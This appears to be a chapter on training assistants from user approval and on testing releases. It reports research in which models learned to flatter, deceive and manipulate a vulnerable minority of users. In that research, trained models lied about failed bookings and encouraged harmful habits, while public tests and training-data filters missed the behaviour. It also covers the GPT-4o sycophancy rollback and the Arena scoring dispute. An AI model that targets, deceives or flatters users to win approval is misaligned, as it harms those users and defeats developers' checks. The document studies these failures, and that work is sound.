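The tilt can also differ between users. Suppose 1,000 customers ask whether the boots they have picked will keep water out, and the boots won't. Most customers want to know, but 20 of them mainly want to hear that they chose well. The table gives invented chances of a thumbs-up:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 980 other customers | 60% | 40% |
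| 20 susceptible customers | 30% | 90% |

An assistant that is always honest can expect a thumbs-up rate of 59.4 per cent, and one that always flatters can expect 41 per cent. An assistant that flatters only the susceptible customers can expect 60.6 per cent, so training on approval favours it. On a dashboard, the change from constant honesty to selective flattery would look like a small improvement.

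The assistant doesn't need to identify susceptible customers with certainty. If q is the probability that a customer is susceptible, flattery gets more approval on average when 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) is greater than 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q), which happens when q is above 25 per cent. A message such as "please tell me I chose well" might be enough to raise q above that level.

### What a model learned from simulated users

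Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds policies like this. They created about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | What happens | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling, and likes encouragement | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
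| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The question reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Each round of training worked like this:

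1. The assistant talked to simulated users, starting from 160 situations per environment.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In most settings this was another copy of Llama, and in the advice setting it was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
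4. They trained the assistant on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.
5. The updated assistant started the next round.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one.

Before training, the assistant behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

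In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, where users cannot see the failed tool call, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users. "Gameable" users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

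The word "gullible" might have made the groups too easy to tell apart, so further experiments used other cues, with equal numbers of each kind of user. In one, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than with the original profiles, possibly because it is more careful with someone described as gullible. In another, the opening situations were identical and the model had to identify users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. With fewer gameable users, the model would have less reason to risk harmful behaviour when unsure which kind of user it was talking to.

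Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, although its training hadn't included any written reasoning. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A developer checking this reasoning for bad intentions would mostly have found kind ones, and written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

### Why standard tests missed it

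Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test adds a user's guess to quiz questions and measures whether the model's accuracy changes. In the other, the model gives feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution, with or without a remark such as "I really like the argument" in the prompt. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For models trained with 2 per cent gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared.

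The tests failed mainly because they never recreated the conditions for the bad behaviour. Quiz questions, for example, didn't include a lonely gambler who wanted permission. Models also carried the behaviour over to topics they hadn't seen in training, and the model trained on advice lied about bookings. A language model that judged conversations like those used in training could spot open encouragement of violence or theft, but it often missed subtle steering. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

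Results from public tests of manipulation also seem to transfer poorly between tasks. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) used 13,590 scenarios to rank six models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments. The average correlation between the environments' rankings was 0.055, so a model that rarely manipulated in a negotiation could easily rank among the more manipulative in another task.

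### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the problem by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even at up to 75 per cent of the training data, these examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer while it continued to harm the same users. One likely reason is that the added examples came from other conversations, so the model learned from them to refuse general harmful requests but still learned from the approval data how to treat a gullible gambler.

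Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. The four versions of this filter used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score, or the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions was clearly best.

The booking example shows how a filter can backfire. The judge could see the failed tool call and was instructed to count hiding errors as deception, so it removed enough lies to stop the model from learning to lie. But conversations in which the model talked the user out of booking, for example by questioning the weather at the destination, still earned approval and often passed the filter, so the model learned to do that instead. Users might never suspect this tactic, whereas they would eventually discover that a booking confirmation was false.

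In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, leaving borderline ones, but the model still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. A clean training set is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and developers also need to test the model's new replies.

### What simulated users can and can't show

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training on approval can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users if those users reward harmful replies. It doesn't show how many real people reward such replies. Parts of the set-up were also unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and users who took the harmful action in the advice setting had a good experience. A model playing a user may approve of replies that no person would.

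Real users rate responses much less often than simulated ones, but this offers little protection when a product has many users. If a million people use an assistant, 2 per cent of them are susceptible and one in 200 of those leaves a rating, the developers will receive 100 ratings from that group. It is unknown whether 100 ratings are enough to teach a model to target these users, and the answer would depend on how clear the cues are.

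El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic about simulations. *Moloch's Bargain*, their related study of models competing for audiences, cites research in which language models reproduced the results of social science experiments with high accuracy. This supports using simulated users to predict common reactions, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict the reactions of unusual or vulnerable people, who matter most here.

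No one appears to have published a direct replication with real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others, in which training on human judgments led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were evaluating answers for the researchers, not seeking help. The ratings from Claude's users described earlier are consistent with this concern, because conversations that risked misleading people received more approval than average, but they don't show that training caused the problem.

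### How people respond to flattering assistants

Experiments with people can test whether flattery changes their judgement and whether they reward it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

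In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned them to a chatbot that approved of their behaviour or one that disapproved. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
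| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Rating of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, includes two further experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict. The effects on judgement were larger in these experiments. In their letters to the other person, 50 per cent of participants who had read an approving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving one. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that a person had written the answer changed the effect on their judgement.

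These results are hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference could therefore come from flattery, criticism or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by having a second model remove affirming language from its answers. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering version didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two studies don't directly conflict, because blaming someone else is different from believing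 you were right. But some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may well have come from the criticism.

People seem to prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

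Naveed and Fain found no such preference when they compared flattering versions with an ordinary assistant. But the ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 54.8 per cent for the version told to put accuracy first. Extra flattery may add little when the standard model is already agreeable. The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation. They also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, although users of the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident.

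Users react differently to different forms of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (a correlation of −0.26) and more when they found it excited (0.24). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01). If approval follows trust, training on approval would remove the obvious compliments and leave the agreement, which is harder to notice. Reactions also vary between users. In the posts about ChatGPT in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users no longer trusted its feedback, while others valued the support.

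### Engagement and dependence

Some companies care about how long people stay and whether they return. Meta's AI-character team used these measures to judge new versions. An agent can raise these numbers by being useful, but also by making it hard to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps used emotional tactics when people tried to say goodbye, and that the tactics kept people talking after they had meant to leave. The study does not establish whether the tactics came from training, the developers' instructions or something else.

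An instruction can be enough to make a model manipulate users. *CogManip* (2026) gave models goals such as prolonging the conversation, increasing the user's dependence or steering the user towards a particular option. With such goals, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance. Training on session length could teach the same behaviour without an explicit instruction, but this is a conjecture.

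*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations in the logs it studied continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These messages may not have caused the longer conversations, since people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to reach such subjects. A reward model for session length would favour the messages anyway, just as Meta's reward model favoured farewells.

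Evidence on dependence comes largely from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), the 439 people who answered a follow-up survey tended to use chatbots intensively if they had done so at first (standardised coefficient 0.43). Sustained companionship was also associated with less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, but this may be because lonely people use companions more. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found more psychological dependence among those who felt engaged, saw the bot as having a will of its own or felt they had a relationship with it. The study doesn't establish whether the dependence came before or after these feelings.

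The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is stronger evidence because it assigned people at random. For three weeks, 1,364 adults in the United States either discussed personal decisions with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring it over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different.

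These effects are small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The topics also involved questionable decisions, where flattery should do the most harm. Even a small effect could matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but a three-week trial can't show whether it would grow or fade. The trial tested flattery, not training for engagement, so the claim that optimising for return visits makes people dependent still hasn't been tested directly.

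### Defences and the evidence for them

Developers can add a penalty that limits how far training moves the model from its starting version. With the standard form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the boots example, flattering a susceptible customer raises the reward by 0.6. If the starting model would flatter her once in 1,000 times, the trained model would do so about 2 per cent of the time with β at 0.2, 29 per cent at 0.1 and 99 per cent at 0.05.

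A strong penalty therefore works, but it holds back useful changes just as much. KTO has a similar setting, which Williams and colleagues set to 0.1, and their models still became harmful. A model's average drift is also an unreliable sign of targeting, because a change that affects 2 per cent of conversations moves the average only a fiftieth as much as the same change everywhere.

Adding a second reward for accuracy can stop flattery from scoring higher than honesty. Suppose that in the boots example an accurate answer gets a bonus and a false one doesn't. The bonus has to be above 0.6 for honesty to score higher with susceptible customers. Honesty already scores higher with the average customer, so a developer who looked only at the average might conclude that no bonus was needed. The accuracy check also has to cover the same conversations as the approval data, which the safety examples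 added in Williams and colleagues' experiment didn't.

A reward for well-being is harder to build. Ibrahim and colleagues needed hundreds of people per group to detect a 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction, so that measure can't be used to score a single reply. It is better suited to comparing whole versions of an assistant over several weeks.

Developers can also wait until the consequences of an answer are known before asking for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) did this in simulation. A language model predicted what the user would do after each answer and what would happen next, and evaluators gave feedback only after seeing the prediction. Models trained this way were better aligned with users' interests than models trained on immediate feedback. The prediction can be wrong without encouraging deception, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

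Asking for feedback later helps when users eventually discover the problem, as with leaky boots. It would help less with personal advice. Over three weeks, people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot, so they might have rated it even higher if asked later.

Developers can test directly whether an agent targets vulnerable users by sending the same request with different user profiles and comparing the answers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) instead used real conversations to estimate how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable people. In its exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, and the companion app Replika gave more advice to strongly attached users. Neither difference is necessarily harmful, but both are worth investigating.

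Comparing named groups wouldn't have caught the model that targeted people who liked red. Developers therefore also need to read a sample of praised conversations, including some from users outside the known risk groups. In the boots example, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of missing the flattery. With 50 praised conversations, the chance would fall to 22 per cent, and with 150 it would be about 1 per cent. These figures assume that the reader recognises flattery.

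Tests with real participants can show whether an assistant's manipulative tactics work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, separates how often a model uses such tactics from how much they change people's beliefs and actions. This distinction is useful because a model could manipulate often without success, or rarely but effectively. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

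Keeping some signals out of training gives developers a measure that the model hasn't learned to raise. The shop could train on approval and use returns only to judge new versions. Meta's AI-character team partly followed this principle by keeping user signals out of its main reward. The booking experiment also suggests why the judge that filters the training data shouldn't be the only one to grade the result, because the model has learned from the behaviour that judge let through. The protection gradually weakens if developers keep choosing the version that does best on the reserved signal, because that also optimises for it.

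Warning users seems to be a weak defence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how it affected them. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people who knew an answer came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

### The case for learning from approval anyway

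A developer who ignores users' approval still has to train the model on someone's preferences, usually those of the company and its paid annotators. They can be wrong about what users need, and users have few ways to correct them besides rating responses. If a chatbot lectures people or refuses reasonable requests, a thumbs-down may be the clearest evidence of the mistake. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback costs little and could help models adapt to different people.

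Paid annotators don't remove the risk of manipulation, since they can also approve of a convincing mistake. They are harder to target because they are outside the conversation, and the model usually knows nothing about them. But being outside the conversation also makes them worse at knowing what a particular user wants.

Critics of relying on user approval also have to explain why an adult who wants comfort shouldn't get it. Most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives. In the three-week trial, which involved different people, those who used the flattering chatbot reported no worse emotional well-being than those who used the neutral or challenging one. A developer who overrides users' preference for the flattering chatbot could be imposing their own taste for blunt advice.

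Users have more than one preference, and a thumbs-up records only what they prefer in the moment. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Someone can enjoy reassurance and still object to being misled. Developers could learn about both preferences by asking users, outside any particular conversation, how they want the assistant to handle disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting users choose would be enough on its own, since so many people choose the flattering version.

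The argument for learning from approval is strongest when users can judge the matter themselves, such as whether answers are too long or the tone is irritating. Personal advice is the hardest case because there may be no agreed standard for judging it. Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit community's verdicts as one standard, and they acknowledge that these may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population. A developer who trains a model not to be swayed by users' approval on such questions is also choosing whose norms it will follow, and should tell users whose they are.

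## Testing a new version on users and deciding whether to release it

Developers can't tell from training alone how a new version will behave with users, so they introduce it in stages, starting with checks that put nobody at risk and ending with a release to everyone.

### The steps of a release

| Step | Who gets the new version | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | Old faults that return, broken tools, wrong prices or dates | Anything that nobody wrote a test for |
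| Expert trial | A few staff | Odd tone, flattery, habits that show over a whole conversation | Rare faults, and needs that staff don't share |
| Small A/B test | A few per cent of users | Changes in common behaviour, such as corrections | Rare or slow harm, and faults that users like |
| Staged rollout | For example 10, then 50 per cent | Rarer faults, overloaded servers | Slow harm |
| Monitoring | Everyone | Faults that appear only at full scale | Gradual change, if nobody still has the old version |
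| Rollback | Everyone returns to the old version | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Harm already done |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked ChatGPT updates at the time. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff then talked to the new model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, a small A/B test compared the new and old versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

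Small tests often miss rare harms. Suppose a new version seriously misleads one user in 100,000. A test on 20,000 people would have an 82 per cent chance of including no such case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the same fault would seriously mislead 5,000 of them. A staged rollout helps because the developers can stop after the first few cases, if someone is looking for them.

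Rolling back an agent is harder than rolling back a chatbot. Restoring the old version of the shopping assistant doesn't cancel orders that the new one placed, and the old version may read customer profiles that the new one filled with mistakes. The shop has to record which version took each action so that staff can find and repair the damage.

### Checking Meta's A/B test

Han and colleagues tested Love reactions, the hearts that users can give Meta's chatbot, and published enough detail for readers to redo the calculation. They used one million prompts per version. At the normal rate of 0.1 per cent, a version would receive about 1,000 hearts. The version with the lower Love weight received 9.7 per cent more, or about 1,097.

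To judge whether chance could explain the extra 97 hearts, they divided the difference in rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two rates, p is their average and N is the number of prompts per version. The result is 0.000097 / 0.0000458, or about 2.1. If the two versions were equally good at earning hearts, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in 3.4 per cent of tests (a p-value of 0.034). That is below the usual limit of 5 per cent, so Meta counts the gain as significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from a gain of 0.7 per cent to one of 19 per cent.

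The formula treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions. One person may send dozens of prompts and give hearts freely, while another never gives any. Because reactions from the same user are correlated, a million prompts carry less information than they would if each came from a different user. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the result. If each user sends m prompts and the correlation between reactions from the same user is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Eleven prompts per user and a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 2. Han and colleagues report neither number, so the 2 in the table is an assumption.

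| | Lower Love weight | Higher Love weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in hearts | 9.7% | 28% |
| z if prompts are independent | 2.1 (p = 0.034) | 5.9 (p = 0.000000004) |
| z with a design effect of 2 | 1.5 (p = 0.13) | 4.2 (p = 0.00003) |
| Design effect that removes significance | About 1.2 | About 9 |

A design effect of 2 divides z by √2. The larger gain would still be clearly statistically significant, but the smaller one would not, even with a design effect of 1.2. The smaller gain may still be real, since the reward model had predicted a rise before the test. Developers can avoid the problem by calculating the standard error from differences between users, for example by repeatedly resampling users instead of individual prompts.

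They should also calculate before the test how much data they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁ at the 5 per cent level, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a 10 per cent gain on a base rate of 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 1.6 million independent prompts per version. With one million, Meta had about a 59 per cent chance of detecting such a gain. A design effect of 2 would double the requirement to 3.3 million. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many prompts.

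The shop will never have that much traffic, so it needs a signal that occurs more often than hearts. It could ask customers whether the basket matched their request. About 1,450 answers per version are enough to detect a rise in satisfaction from 80 to 84 per cent.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while developers try to improve another. Han and colleagues recommend using their predicted Love score to screen new versions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. Their results show that the choice of checks affects which versions pass. Suppose Meta had allowed helpfulness to fall by at most 0.1 and safety violations to rise by at most one percentage point. The version with the lower Love weight would have passed the helpfulness check, with a fall of 0.07, while the version with the higher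 weight would have failed. Both would have failed the safety check, because violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 points respectively. A guardrail on needless refusals would have stopped neither version, because such refusals became slightly less common in both.

Developers often treat a new version as safe when the change in a guardrail metric isn't statistically significant. This makes a version easier to pass with a small test, which rarely finds anything significant. A better rule is to set the largest harm the company would accept, called the margin, and pass the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies on the safe side of the margin.

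Suppose customers return 160 of 8,000 purchases made with the old shopping assistant and 168 of 8,000 made with the new one. The return rate has risen from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. The new version passes if the margin, the largest rise the shop will accept, is 0.6 points, but fails if it is 0.3. Failing means that the shop can't rule out an unacceptable rise, not that the new assistant caused more returns. If the true return rate hadn't changed, the shop would need about 34,000 purchases per version to pass the stricter margin reliably.

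Each extra guardrail also raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten unrelated guardrails each have a 5 per cent chance of blocking a harmless version, a harmless version will be blocked about 40 per cent of the time. A team that sees alarms this often will start to ignore them, so it is better to have four or five guardrails that the company will act on.

### When to stop the test and how long to keep watching

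Many teams check a running test every day and stop when the result becomes significant, which makes a false positive more likely. If the two versions are identical and the developers check at five evenly spaced points, they will see p below 0.05 at least once about 14 per cent of the time. With ten checks, the figure is about 19 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to fix the end date in advance and wait until then to decide. A team that wants to be able to stop early can use a stricter limit at every check. With five checks, a limit of about 0.016 keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. Meta's smaller gain, with p at 0.034, wouldn't have met that limit. Stopping for harm is different, because continuing by mistake may hurt people, while withdrawing a version by mistake only causes a delay. The shop should check for double charges every hour and not wait for statistical significance before stopping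 the test.

Users also react to the change itself. A different tone may please people for a week because it is new, and a better layout may annoy them until they learn it. Both are called novelty effects, although the second lowers approval at first. If approval is six points higher in each customer's first week with the new version and only two points higher in their fourth, an average over the month would exaggerate the lasting gain. If the test runs for more than a few days, developers can plot the difference in approval against the time since each customer first saw the new version, or look separately at newcomers, who have no old version to compare it with.

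Some effects build up over months and several releases. To measure these, developers keep a long-term holdout, a small random group that stays on an old version while everyone else receives the updates. If ten releases each make the assistant slightly more agreeable, the A/B test for each release may miss the change, but the difference between the holdout and everyone else will keep growing. A holdout could also show whether users start to depend on the assistant or gradually give up on it.

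Holdouts have drawbacks. People in the group miss real improvements, and developers have to keep the old model running for them. The old version also can't stay entirely unchanged, because it still needs security and safety fixes. When a difference appears, developers know that something in six months of releases caused it, but not which release. The group shrinks as people leave, and if more of them leave one version than the other, the comparison becomes less fair. A shop with few customers may detect only large effects this way.

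### Side-by-side votes and public arenas

A side-by-side comparison needs far fewer reactions than a test that counts hearts. If users prefer the new version 55 per cent of the time, about 780 independent votes give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference.

Public arenas use such votes to rank models from many companies. The best known is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one or declares a tie.

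A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same kind of formula that turns annotators' comparisons into a reward model. It gives each model a score and chooses the scores that best explain all the votes. On the usual scale, a model with score R_A beats one with score R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

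A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64 per cent of their comparisons, and one that leads by 50 points wins about 57 per cent. The formula also predicts results for models that haven't been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, it predicts that A will beat C 76 per cent of the time. The scores are reliable only if preferences are consistent in this way, chains of comparisons link all the models, and the votes behind each score are a fair sample.

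In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the arena violated the last condition. They examined about two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies had tested many private versions and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

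The best score among several versions is partly luck, as it is with the optimisers that choose among candidate repairs. To show this on the arena, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation results are less clear, because it puts the expected benefit of submitting 10 versions at about 100 points in one place and that of submitting 20 versions at about 50 points in another.

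LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality, so the size of its gains does not show how large gains would be on the arena. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any company could test private versions if there was capacity.

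Both sides are partly right. The overlap shows that the two copies didn't really differ, but a company that publishes the luckier score still benefits from the noise. With margins of about ±20 points, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Votes collected after the choice reduce this error, by roughly half if they make up half the total. Some of the gain from testing 27 different versions is also legitimate, because the company may have found a better model.

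The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, and that adding arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that a language model, not people, judged that benchmark. The objection fairly limits the claim, but it doesn't show that the data gave no advantage. LMArena also put open models' share of the arena at 40.9 per cent and criticised the paper for counting only 8.8 per cent. But the paper reports fully open models (8.9 per cent) separately from those with only public weights (29.7 per cent), and together they make up 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

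The arena has since changed some rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test several private versions. If a company releases one, that version's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The arena also publishes a list of retired models, which addresses the complaint that it had quietly withdrawn 205 of them. It hasn't adopted the paper's first recommendation, to require companies to publish every private score.

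Developers who compare eight versions in an A/B test should test the winner again on users who weren't in the first test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users passed several of the checks described above. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For the flattering update, developers combined separate changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it alone.

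One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the resulting sycophancy. It also found that memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened in general. These were early assessments, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the causes.

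The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. The company therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

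| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full return to the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

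According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The rollout took about a day, so there was little time to learn from the first users before everyone had the update.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds detail from current and former employees. The version, known internally as HH, won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI said its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, which would mean the release process had no place for such a warning.

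The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. An older version can have the same problem as the one it replaces, so developers should run any new test on the old version too.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert trials, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would change how it used feedback to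 favour long-term satisfaction.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores (lower means less sycophantic) for answers to conversations like those in ChatGPT. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69 per cent lower with the main model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent lower among paying users.

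Scoring the replies in an A/B test finds flattery even when users enjoy it, which fills the gap that the April release exposed. The offline result is weaker evidence because OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score well without flattering less. The results from live traffic make it less likely that the improvement is limited to the stored cases, but OpenAI reported them without underlying rates or margins of error.

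OpenAI continued to use signals from users to shape the product. GPT-5 included a router, which decides whether a fast or a slower model answers, and OpenAI trained it on users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness. OpenAI has said more about its tests than about how much weight it now gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the models themselves, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it kept its promise about long-term satisfaction.

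In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the company still had commercial reasons to trust the A/B test. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

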